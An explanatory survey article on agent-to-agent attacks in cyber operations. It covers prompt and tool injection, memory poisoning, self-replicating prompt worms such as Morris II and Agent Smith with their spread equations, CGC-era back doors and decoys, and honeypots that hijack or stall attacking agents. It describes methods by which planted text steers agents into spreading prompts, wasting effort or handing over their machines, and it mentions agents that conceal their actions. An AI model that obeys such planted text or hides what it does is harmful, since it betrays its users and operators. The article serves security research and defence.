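# How AI Agents Attack and Sabotage Each Other in Cyber Operations

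## How one AI agent can interfere with another

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to write and review software and to guard networks, and attackers use them to break into networks. These agents increasingly work in the same places, such as a shared code repository, a company's chat channels, or a server that one agent is attacking and another is defending. There, one agent can mislead or disable another without altering the other's model, sometimes just by changing something the other will read.

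### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines the user's goal with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. The model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses its next step. The model uses this context to produce either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

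One request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, whose results accumulate in the model's context. (When the context grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.) The user's words can soon make up a small part of the context, and much of the rest is files, web pages and error messages written by other people or programs.

Suppose a company uses an agent to review changes to a phone app that still has to run on older phones. Someone has edited a note in the project's folder, adding the false statement that the company has dropped support for those phones. A programmer asks the agent to review a change that would crash the app on older phones. The model requests the changed files and the project notes, and the software adds both to the context. The false statement gives the model what looks like a good reason to ignore the problem, and it approves the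 change. Nothing in the loop has malfunctioned. The file reader returned the note accurately, and a careful human reviewer who was new to the company might well have made the same mistake.

### Data and instructions

Older systems also failed to separate content from commands. Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T fixed this by redesigning the switch so that control signals travelled on their own channel, which became standard in the 1980s (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Similarly, in an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the text to the database separately from the command, so the database can never interpret it as one.

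Language models have no separate channel for instructions. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a file all reach it as one sequence. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this with text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the system and the text arrives inside a document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text as a user of the system.

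Developers try to label the different kinds of text a model receives. Codex gives every item in its initial prompt a role, and the roles rank in priority from system through developer and user down to assistant. Such labels can make injection harder, but David C objects that they impose a distinction the underlying technology does not make. They can also give high priority to the wrong text. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* reports that Codex loads the project-instruction files it finds in a repository ahead of the user's message, and Bolin lists "user instructions" from such sources under the user's role. If one of those files contained the false statement about older phones, that statement would have the same priority as the programmer's own request.

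David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as injection attacks on databases were, and suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. On this view, it is sensible to use ordinary code to limit what a model can do while it handles untrusted text. This is a judgement about current models rather than a proof, but it is consistent with how the loop works.

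Even if the code reviewer perfectly separated data from instructions, it would still approve the faulty change, because the project note contains a false statement rather than an instruction. The model correctly treats that statement as data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, makes this distinction by listing "malicious data injection" separately from prompt injection. To catch the error, the reviewer would need provenance, meaning a record of who changed the note and when, or a second source for the same fact.

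### Four routes to an agent

Another party can reach an agent through its inputs, its tools, the messages it gets from other agents and its stored memory. The project note is an ordinary input, like a web page, an email or a support ticket. Altering an input like this requires the least access. The most constrained attacker that Kim and colleagues consider is an outsider who can do only that, and they describe this attacker as highly realistic.

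People use "tool poisoning" to mean several things. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the term for tampering with a tool's description, its code or the results it returns. A poisoned description can mislead an agent that never calls the tool, because the context usually includes the descriptions of all connected tools. Poisoned code can do harm without misleading the model. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends the message as asked and also secretly sends a copy to the attacker. MITRE has a separate category, tool data poisoning, for cases where a tool that has not been tampered with fetches a doctored file. The false project note belongs in that category, and replacing the file reader would not help because the fault is in the note.

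Connected tools also fall outside some of an agent's protections. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. Codex reaches many other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox these tools and that each must enforce its own limits.

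When several agents share a job, an agent called the orchestrator divides the work among the others and combines their results. Each report an agent sends is added to the receiving agent's context as text. Suppose a second agent tests the phone app, reads the same false note and reports to the reviewer that older phones are out of scope. The reviewer sees only the tester's conclusion, not the note behind it. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that dangers arising from connections between agents, such as cascading failures and harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent, are gaps in the whole system that no repair to a single agent can close. That is too strong for the phone app, because a tester that checked the note would have stopped the error. But whoever runs the reviewer may have no control over the tester, and in that case the argument is more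 convincing.

Stored memory makes the damage last. If the reviewer saves the "fact" about older phones, correcting the note the next day does not remove it from memory, and next month's review starts from the falsehood. Kim and colleagues attribute memory poisoning to internal attackers, who can already access an agent's components, and call such attacks severe but less practical. MITRE's entry describes a much easier attack, in which an outsider plants a memory by prompt injection because agents write to memory during normal conversation. MITRE's account seems closer to how agents with memory work, since the agent itself does the writing.

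### Attackers, traps and conflicting tasks

An attacking agent may use these routes to mislead an agent doing ordinary work, as when one targeted AI code reviewers on the code-hosting site GitHub in February 2026. A defender with legitimate access to a server may plant false or distracting text there to mislead an intruding agent. Agents can also wreck each other's work with no attacker present, because people gave them tasks that cannot both succeed, as in an Anthropic experiment of August 2026.

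Findings about one of these relations do not easily generalize to the others. An attacker can often study a code reviewer beforehand and try again after a failure. A defender usually has to set a trap without knowing which model will encounter it. Agents with conflicting tasks may both have permission to change the same files, so either can delete the other's work without deceiving it, and a filter for hostile text will not prevent this.

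It also matters where an attack began. An agent may originate an attack, by choosing the target or writing the misleading text itself, or only carry it, by passing on text that a person wrote, as the tester would if a human had doctored the project note. MITRE has entries for both. Models are carriers in "LLM Prompt Self-Replication", where an injected text causes a model to repeat it in its output, from which it can reach other models. In "Deploy AI Agent", an attacker launches an agent inside the victim's systems, gives it a goal and tools, and leaves it to work out the means. MITRE notes that the attacker gives up some control by doing this.

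Real cases can fall in between. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an espionage campaign that people had started but in which an AI agent handled much of the coordination. Anthropic said the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, and that their use of the agent set the campaign apart. One way to sort such cases is to remove all the text that a human attacker wrote for the target and ask whether the target would still have met something misleading. With a self-replicating prompt, it would not. If a person had told an agent only to get a change accepted, and the agent had come up with the false note itself, the note would still exist. The person would remain responsible for the goal, but the agent would have originated the attack.

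### What a threat model must state

A claim that an attack works or a defence holds means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can write to, what they know and what they want. An attack that nearly always succeeds for someone who can edit an agent's memory directly may be useless to someone who can only send it an email. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access at the moment of attack. External attackers can alter only material that the agent may fetch, user-level attackers can put text into the agent's requests, and internal attackers can reach its components.

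*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model for agents that run on a user's own computer. The attacker has no direct access to the computer but can place any content in the documents, web pages, messages and tool outputs that the agent reads. Chen and colleagues assume that prompt injection has already succeeded, so the agent acts for the attacker, using the agent's own permissions. The attacker wants to change the agent's later behaviour by corrupting its memory, instructions or configuration. Chen and colleagues trust the core of the operating system, as well as the monitoring and backup software, which runs under a separate account. They exclude attacks on the model's training and any attacker who controls both the agent and its defences.

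Because the assumptions are this definite, Chen and colleagues can say precisely where the difficulty lies. Take an operation $a$ that the attacker induces and a legitimate operation $\ell$ on the same file. Write $\pi_O(x)$ for what a security mechanism receives about an operation $x$: which account made it, which file it touched, what kind of change it was. If

$$\pi_O(a) = \pi_O(\ell),$$

then a mechanism restricted to that information must treat the two alike, and if it blocks the attack it also blocks the honest update. An agent that saves a false fact about older phones and one that saves a true fact can produce exactly this match.

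Chen and colleagues' threat model does not specify how much the attacker knows about the defences. This omission matters because they also classify attacks by the size and timing of the change, and those choices are far more useful to an attacker who knows what the monitor measures. Attackers can also learn during an attack, and MITRE lists several ways for them to discover an agent's tools, its data sources and the events that trigger it.

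### The public catalogues

Most of the names for these threats come from two public catalogues. One is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published by OWASP, an open community that produces guidance on software security. OWASP credits more than 100 experts with helping to develop the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it under the same title on 9 December 2025. The definitions below draw on their announcement and on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

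| OWASP category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent leaks or oversteps the access it inherited |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plugin or agent alters behaviour or exposes data |
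| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content changes behaviour long after the agent first met it |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action |
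| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account |

Some of these categories describe a route and others describe an effect, so one event can fall under several. The doctored project note could count as ASI06, and also as ASI08 once the tester passes it on. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the list as a response to real incidents, and they name an example for six of the ten categories. They name none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two categories that bear most directly on groups of agents.

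ATLAS is larger and more technical. In it, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining entry or stealing data. The July 2026 edition has 16 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with industry partners, and a move to monthly releases.

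MITRE also labels each technique's maturity as "feasible", "demonstrated" or, if attackers have used it in real attacks, "realized". In the July 2026 edition, tampering with a tool's code is labeled realized, while poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and self-replicating prompts are labeled demonstrated. Tool data poisoning, the entry that fits the false project note, is labeled only feasible, even though it requires less of an attacker than tampering with a tool's code.

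## From competing programs to self-spreading prompts, 2016 to 2024

Automated systems were deceiving each other years before language models could do useful security work. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven systems tried to break each other's software while repairing their own, with no human help. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* puts the prize money at nearly $4 million. DARPA (2016) confirmed that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, scored highest.

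None of these systems was a language model. Mayhem found flaws mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one crashes it. It also used symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would send a program down a particular path. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution with the rest. But the systems did read material made by their opponents, so each team had a reason to booby-trap the material its opponents' systems would read.

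### Why rivals could read each other's patches

The organisers gave every system the same small network programs, each with a flaw that its author had put there on purpose. A system could submit a patched version of its own copy and attacks on its rivals' copies. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they and the other organisers scored each program in each round:

$$\text{score} = A \times S \times \left(1 + \frac{k}{6}\right)$$

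Here $A$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the program still worked, $S$ is 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any did, and $k$ is how many of the six rivals' copies the system broke into. A system scored $1 \times 2 \times 1.33 = 2.67$ if its program worked fully, no rival broke into it, and the system broke into two rivals' copies.

A system that replaced a program scored zero for that program for one round, during which its rivals could download the patched version. Team Shellphish (2017) explain in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that this access ruled out patches that worked only if nobody inspected them. Rivals could search a patch for remaining flaws or, as Brumley points out, steal it and submit it as their own.

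### Back doors and decoys

Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, put a back door into every patched program it fielded, in case rivals copied its patches. Mechanical Phish could have broken into any copy a rival ran, but other systems could not use the back door because they could not compute the answer it required in the time allowed. Price and colleagues learned in interviews afterwards that several teams had done the same. The researchers had expected this because some teams had complained early on that others might free-ride on their patches. No system redeployed a back-doored program, so the back doors never caught anyone, though they may have deterred some teams from copying.

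The accounts by the winners and runners-up don't mention such back doors. Brumley discusses the theft of patches but not this countermeasure, and GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, about the second-placed system Xandra, is mostly about how Xandra handled sample inputs. It remains unclear whether Mayhem or Xandra also carried back doors.

Shellphish's other precautions probably mattered more. The organisers had published the teams' patches so that rivals would examine them, but Mechanical Phish added code to its patches that could stall or overload the tools used to study them. It also added fake weaknesses to mislead rivals. Some of these patches also broke the live visualisation for the audience. Shellphish assumed that other teams had taken similar precautions, so it did not risk running its heavier analysis on their patches, and it knew of no team that did.

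A decoy worked better than any of the back doors. One system put a simple flaw in most of its patched programs. Rivals could easily find and exploit the flaw on their analysis machines, but no attack could reach it on the contest's own hardware. Jordan Wiens, in a mailing-list thread that includes Aitel (2017), *CGC Wrapup Video*, identified the system as Rubeus, from Raytheon's Deep Red team. Several opponents attacked the decoy, and Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that some of them dropped working attacks to do so. He also found that an apparent bug in the code hiding the decoy crashed the patched services many times, which lost Rubeus points for availability.

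The rivals were right that the flaw existed and could be exploited, but it could not be exploited where it mattered. The decoy resembles the false project note about older phones, which also gave a reader a sound reason for a bad decision.

One team tried sabotage. After its attacks scored, they tied up the victim's processor, which could slow the victim's other programs and lower their scores. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this worked, but it was a plausible way to hurt an opponent, since at least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty patches.

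None of this trickery seems to have decided the contest. Competitors broke only 20 of the 82 challenges, and Shellphish estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to patching downtime alone. It calculated that a team that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than the 254,452 that won Shellphish third place. Mayhem won despite being offline for most of the second half.

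DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in 2025. Its systems found and fixed flaws in real open-source software instead of attacking and defending against one another, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest. This made the contest more useful to software maintainers but gave the finalists little reason to trap each other.

### Prompts that copy themselves

The 2016 decoy depended on a technical difference between the contest's machines and its rivals' analysis tools. With language models, ordinary sentences can do the same job. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications they had built on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. In one demonstration, an email assistant read a message containing injected text and sent that text to other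 people in the user's address book. This showed that an injection could spread, but not how often it would succeed in doing so.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied spread between email assistants in much more detail in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). Their assistants stored past emails and, when drafting a reply, retrieved the ones that looked relevant. The attacker sends an email containing text that induces the model to copy that text into whatever it writes. The assistant stores the email and later retrieves it while answering somebody else. The reply carries a copy to that person, whose assistant stores it in turn, so the text can spread without anyone clicking on anything.

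They called the result Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, and tested it with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, a small open model that accepts images. The prompt spread together with a harmful task, such as sending spam or extracting personal details from the user's emails. To infect an assistant, the worm needed the assistant to retrieve the email containing the prompt and the model to follow it. The researchers also built a detector that caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate messages. They ran all of these tests on assistants they had set up themselves.

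Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) studied how an injected prompt can spread within a single team of agents. One agent might read outside documents, another might have access to data, and a third might run code. A prompt injected into a document reaches the first agent, which repeats it in its message to the next, and each agent does the part of the attack that its tools allow. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, teams were susceptible even when the agents did not see all of each other's messages. The prompt could spread to whichever agent had the access the attack required, which weakens the normally sensible precaution of dividing tools among agents.

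### One image and a million agents

The largest of these demonstrations used an image. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated a crowd of agents that chat in pairs. In each round, the software randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers. Each questioner picks an image from its album and sends it to its partner with a question about it. The partner answers and adds the image to its own album. An album holds ten images by default, and once it is full, each new image replaces the oldest.

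The attackers altered an image almost imperceptibly so that the questioner would tend to pick it, whatever it planned to talk about, and ask a harmful question, and the answerer would tend to give a harmful answer. They tuned the image on 512 chat records from a separate group of 64 agents, then placed it in one agent's album.

Most of the agents ran on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. In a group of 256, between 88% and 94% of agents had produced the exact harmful text at least once by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24. Jailbreaking one agent per round by hand would have reached at most an eighth of the group in 32 rounds. The attack also worked on InstructBLIP and in a group split evenly between the two models, although the attackers tuned the image on both models for the mixed group.

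For the run with a million agents, Gu and colleagues saved computing time by planting the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. The image infected almost every agent before round 32. The paper's claim that an infection can spread from one agent to a million therefore depends partly on the smaller runs and on a mathematical model of the spread.

### The infection equation

Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a questioner who carries it passes it to a partner who does not, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. In a random pair, the questioner carries the image and the answerer does not with probability $c(1-c)$. There is one pair for every two agents, so new infections raise the share by $\beta c(1-c)/2$ per round, while recovery lowers it by $\gamma c$:

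$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

At the start very few agents carry the image, so $1-c$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly $(\beta/2 - \gamma)c$. The infection grows only if $\beta > 2\gamma$, and then it levels off at a share of $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, it dies out no matter how many agents carried the image at first. The factor of 2 appears because only half the agents ask questions in any round and only questioners can infect others. If the image always passes on ($\beta = 1$), the defenders must clean at least half of all carriers every round to end the infection.

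The equation also gives the number of rounds $T$ that an infection needs to get from one agent among $N$ to a share $c_T$:

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-c_T\beta}\right]$$

Gu and colleagues work this out for perfect transmission and no recovery ($\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$). Going from a million agents to a billion raises the $\ln N$ term by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ and changes nothing else. That term is multiplied by 2, so the increase adds about 14 rounds. With the same values, reaching 90% of 256 agents should take $2(\ln 256 + \ln 9) \approx 15.5$ rounds. In the simulations it took 15 to 17, counting every agent that had produced the harmful text at least once.

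The formula slightly overstates how fast the infection spreads, because it treats infection as continuous when the agents chat in rounds. Under the round-by-round rule that it approximates, the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average, and a thousandfold increase takes about 17 rounds instead of 14. This makes little practical difference, because the number of rounds still grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a larger population offers very little protection.

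Gu and colleagues left finding a practical defence that meets this threshold as an open problem. Shrinking the albums to two images makes agents forget faster, which raises $\gamma$. In the simulations, this cut the share of agents producing harmful text at round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%, but the infection still passed 90% a few rounds later. Randomly resizing, flipping and compressing the images also failed to stop it once the attackers had allowed for these changes and altered their image more heavily.

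Some attacks failed. When the attackers altered the image only very slightly, it sometimes kept spreading from album to album, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the harmful text. A defender who looked only for bad behaviour would have concluded that those agents were clean.

### How far the early results carry over

*Agent Smith* is strong evidence that infection can spread exponentially among agents built like the ones it simulated, but much weaker evidence about agents that do real work. In every simulated conversation, one agent passed another an image, which the recipient always kept, and the agents had no other job. A code reviewer that opens only the files it needs would have a much lower $\beta$. Real agents also do not meet at random, since some read nearly everything that passes through a company and others deal with one colleague.

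The models were weak by later standards. Gu and colleagues also tried written injections on their agents, but these infected none of them. Written prompts did spread in tests by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi and by Lee and Tiwari, which included stronger models. This is probably because a model has to be fairly good at following instructions to both carry out an injected prompt and copy it accurately. Better models may refuse such prompts more often, but when they don't refuse, they can spread the prompt more reliably.

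People also wrote or designed every seed, so the agents in these early experiments carried attacks but did not originate them.

### Studies of spread in 2026

Later researchers have replaced albums and random pairs with setups closer to how agents now work. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents start each session with an empty chat and use files to carry information between sessions. Two agents exchange messages, and then a language model judge inspects the files that the target agent has changed. The judge counts the target as infected only if the files substantially reflect the planted idea and contain directives likely to make the agent spread it in its next session.

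This test is demanding but useful, because an agent that believes a false idea but never mentions it doesn't pass the infection on. The experimenters repeat the test along a chain, with each newly infected agent meeting the next clean one, to see whether the idea weakens as it spreads. If the chance of infection at each meeting is $p$, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents interact with more than $1/p$ others. At $p = 0.2$, for instance, each agent would have to meet more than five. This rule of thumb leaves out recovery and assumes that most of the agents met are still clean. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the spread as an epidemic, and includes mutation as well as contagion and recovery. Mutation matters more for text, which agents can reword as they pass it on, than for Gu and colleagues' image, which passed between albums unchanged.

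*AgentWorm* (2026) puts recovery back in. Its agents never got rid of the worm by themselves in tests over MCP, so the model assumes that people or automated tools clean each infected agent with probability $\gamma$ per cycle. If each agent contacts $k$ others per cycle and the attack success rate is $\text{ASR}$, the number of infected agents among $N$ settles at

$$I^* = N\left(1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1 + k\cdot\text{ASR})}\right)$$

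as long as this is above zero. It has the same form as the level in *Agent Smith*, with a cleaning rate divided by an infection rate. One of the scenarios has operators cleaning half of all infected agents each cycle. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the infection dies out if $k \cdot \text{ASR}$ is 1 or less, so agents with ten contacts each would be safe only from attacks that succeed at most 10% of the time. These curves are projections that start from measured success rates. Nobody observed an outbreak of this size, and the model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts.

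*AgentWorm* also goes too far in holding that an outbreak is guaranteed whenever each infected agent infects more than one other on average. The average can hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced who infected whom in 12 large simulated runs, where the infection travelled in items that agents wrote and others read. Among agents infected by step 30, about 20 steps before the runs ended, 43% infected no one, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. When spread is this uneven, an infection that starts in an ordinary agent can easily die out by chance, even if the average is well above one. An infection that starts in an agent that many others read is much more dangerous than the average suggests.

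This unevenness also lets defenders focus their efforts, whereas *Agent Smith*'s condition seems to require them to clean up the whole population quickly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening what the most widely read agents write, which could prevent a disproportionate share of the spread. The screening would have to be fast, because when an infected item infected a reader, the median delay after it was written was three steps.

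## Defenders plant traps for attacking agents, 2024 to 2026

To break into a server, an attacking agent has to read what the server sends back. The server's owner controls those replies, so defenders can use prompt injection too. Security teams already used honeypots, decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch, to catch human intruders. In late 2024 researchers began adding text to honeypots to influence language models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, traces this to two groups working at about the same time. One group's honeypot got attacking agents to reveal themselves, and the other's got them to sabotage their own attacks.

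### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a system that sabotages attacking agents. It runs on the machine it protects and adds decoy services beside the real ones, such as a file server that lets anyone in or a login page with an obvious flaw. Mantis waits until an agent exploits a decoy, then inserts text into the decoy's reply to steer the agent. The text is hidden from any person who views the reply. Waiting for the exploit makes honest visitors unlikely to set off the trap. It also makes the trap more effective, because agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress with an attack.

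Mantis can pursue either of two aims. The passive aim is to waste the attacker's time and money. The planted text sends the agent into a fake file system, and Mantis creates new folders whenever the agent opens one, so the search never ends. A human would soon notice the trap, but none of the agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested abandoned the search.

This kind of trap, a tarpit, also raises the attacker's bill, because providers charge for each token a model reads. If a folder listing is $L$ tokens long and the agent keeps the last $k$ listings in its context, then $n$ steps in the tarpit add roughly $n \times k \times L$ tokens. The defender can raise $L$ by inventing more folders. Pasquini and colleagues measured the bill over ten steps. It rose with the number of folders, though much less for agents that summarised or cut off long results.

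An active trap aims to take over the computer the attacker's agent is working from. Its planted text leads the agent to run a program that gives the defender remote control.

The test ran three publicly available attacking agents against three practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. The agents used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had to extend one agent, PentestGPT, so that it could work without a human. Each agent started with only the machine's address and had 30 rounds to break in and find a secret file. The defender won only if the agent failed to get the file and the sabotage worked. The tarpit worked if the agent was still inside it when the rounds ran out.

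The agents got the file in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in 11 of 450 runs with it. Pasquini and colleagues put the defender's success rate at about 95.4%, although their individual results come to slightly less than 95%. The counterattack was a little more reliable than the tarpit because it required only one mistake from the agent.

Hack The Box rates all three machines "very easy", which mostly doesn't weaken the test. An agent could break into two of them in about five or six rounds, so the decoy had to draw it away from a real flaw that was easy to find. On two harder machines, PentestGPT failed every time without any defence, so its failures there with Mantis running are little evidence that Mantis works.

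A bigger problem is that the researchers compared Mantis with no defence, rather than with the same decoys without the planted text. The decoys alone might have used up some of an agent's rounds, which might explain part of the fall in successful break-ins. They can't explain the counterattacks, since no agent would have handed over its own machine without the planted text. The attackers also didn't know that Mantis existed. Schneier (2024), in *Prompt Injection Defenses Against LLM Cyberattacks*, judged that Mantis wasn't the solution but that something like it could be part of one.

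### Striking back

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that hacking back raises ethical and legal concerns, and they kept their tests inside isolated machines. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and neither contains a general exception for victims who retaliate. Even if the attacker's agent opened the connection, the defender designed the trick and would be using a computer without its owner's permission. Attackers also often work from computers they have hijacked, so a counterattack may hit another victim. The tarpit avoids most of these problems because everything the defender does happens on the defender's own machine.

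Even a successful counterattack gains the defender very little if a careful attacker runs the agent in a sandbox that holds nothing of value. ARTEX, an open-source tool that directs a team of attacking agents, has not provided this protection by default. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reported that two security teams had shown how a targeted system could run code in the container where ARTEX keeps its credentials.

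The security firm NebuSec built seven honeypots for the attacking agent ARTEX. In lab tests, six of them got NebuSec's code running inside ARTEX's container in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in 8 of 8. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) notes that none of the working traps used prompt injection, and that the lab result is not a real-world success rate. The Danish company Baldur did use planted text. It first got ARTEX to waste effort attacking itself, and later gained control of the machine ARTEX was running on, according to *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026). ARTEX suspected a trap at first, but Baldur's researchers got past its suspicion.

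These results are bad news for anyone who runs ARTEX carelessly, but they may not last. David recommends running each task in a disposable sandbox with no secrets and restricted network access, and criminals can follow this advice as easily as companies can.

### Traps without planted instructions

Traps can exploit more than an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) groups 15 techniques under 6 strategies. Most of the techniques exploit models' biases, their limited memory or the way they divide text into tokens, rather than relying on prompt injection.

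Biases make an agent's choice of target predictable. Pasquini and colleagues also found that after a first scan, their agents almost always chose whichever service looked weakest, which is why an inviting decoy works. An agent's context is also limited, so a trap that produces a lot of material can push out what the agent learned earlier or keep it in a loop. Because a model reads tokens and not letters, it can mishandle text that an ordinary program would process correctly. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues use such weaknesses to hide real assets, trap agents, and expose them with honey-tokens, which are fake credentials or records that reveal an intruder when used.

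They tested the defences on 11 practice machines, without assuming any knowledge of the attacker's model, and report that the defences protected all 11. They also released a tool, CHeaT, that inserts the traps into a network automatically. Practice machines are much simpler than a company's network, though, where staff and their software have to work around the traps.

*Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake assets and a credential that raises an alert when someone uses it. These decoys don't rely on planted instructions, so defenders don't have to guess how a particular model will respond to such instructions. Installing a trap often goes along with fixing a real weakness, so any improvement may come from the fix rather than the trap. *Optional Traps* therefore compares a system that has only been hardened with one that has the same hardening plus deception, and notes that few earlier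 studies did this.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which lets the attack succeed somewhere harmless. A language model reads a web application's source code and plans decoys for it. Once a visitor's behaviour confirms an attack, a router sends that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX never compromised the real application in either version of this defence. In about half of the runs its attack worked on the copy, so it had found a real flaw but exploited it on the wrong target, much as the teams that attacked Rubeus's decoy did in 2016. It also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

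Roh and colleagues say that their defence redirects a working attack but does not stop it. An attacker would still reach the real application if its first few requests did the damage before the router had confirmed anything.

Some newer honeypots also adapt during the attack. A fixed decoy can stop being convincing when an agent changes its plan, so *AgentTrap* (2026) makes each false reply fit the agent's latest action and the earlier replies. In its opening example, the honeypot gets the attacking agent to reveal the key to the agent's own AI service.

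### Context bombs

In July 2026 Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, used the attacking model's guardrails to stop it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts on forbidden subjects, each stored as the value of a decoy secret such as a password. When an agent reads the secret, the text enters its context, and either the model refuses to continue or the provider's filter cuts it off. The decoy also alerts the defender. Tracebit took the idea partly from malware that contained text meant to mislead the AI tools inspecting it.

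The subject of the text has to suit the model. Text about dangerous biology stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text about topics politically sensitive in China often stopped GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers. Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, since an agent that has reached the secret has already shown that it will hack.

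Texts that worked were hard to find. By the time an agent reads the decoy, its context usually holds tens of thousands of tokens from the attack, and most texts that cause a refusal on their own no longer do so. Tracebit screened many candidates in a small simulated environment and used in the main test only the ones that worked.

That test used an imitation company account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. The agents started with low-level access and instructions to do as much as they could without destroying anything. Tracebit scored 152 runs, some in a clean account and the rest in an otherwise identical account with one decoy containing a context bomb.

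| Average over the five models | Clean account | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

The rate of administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Full takeovers, which Tracebit defines as administrator access plus a lasting foothold, fell from 36% to 1%.

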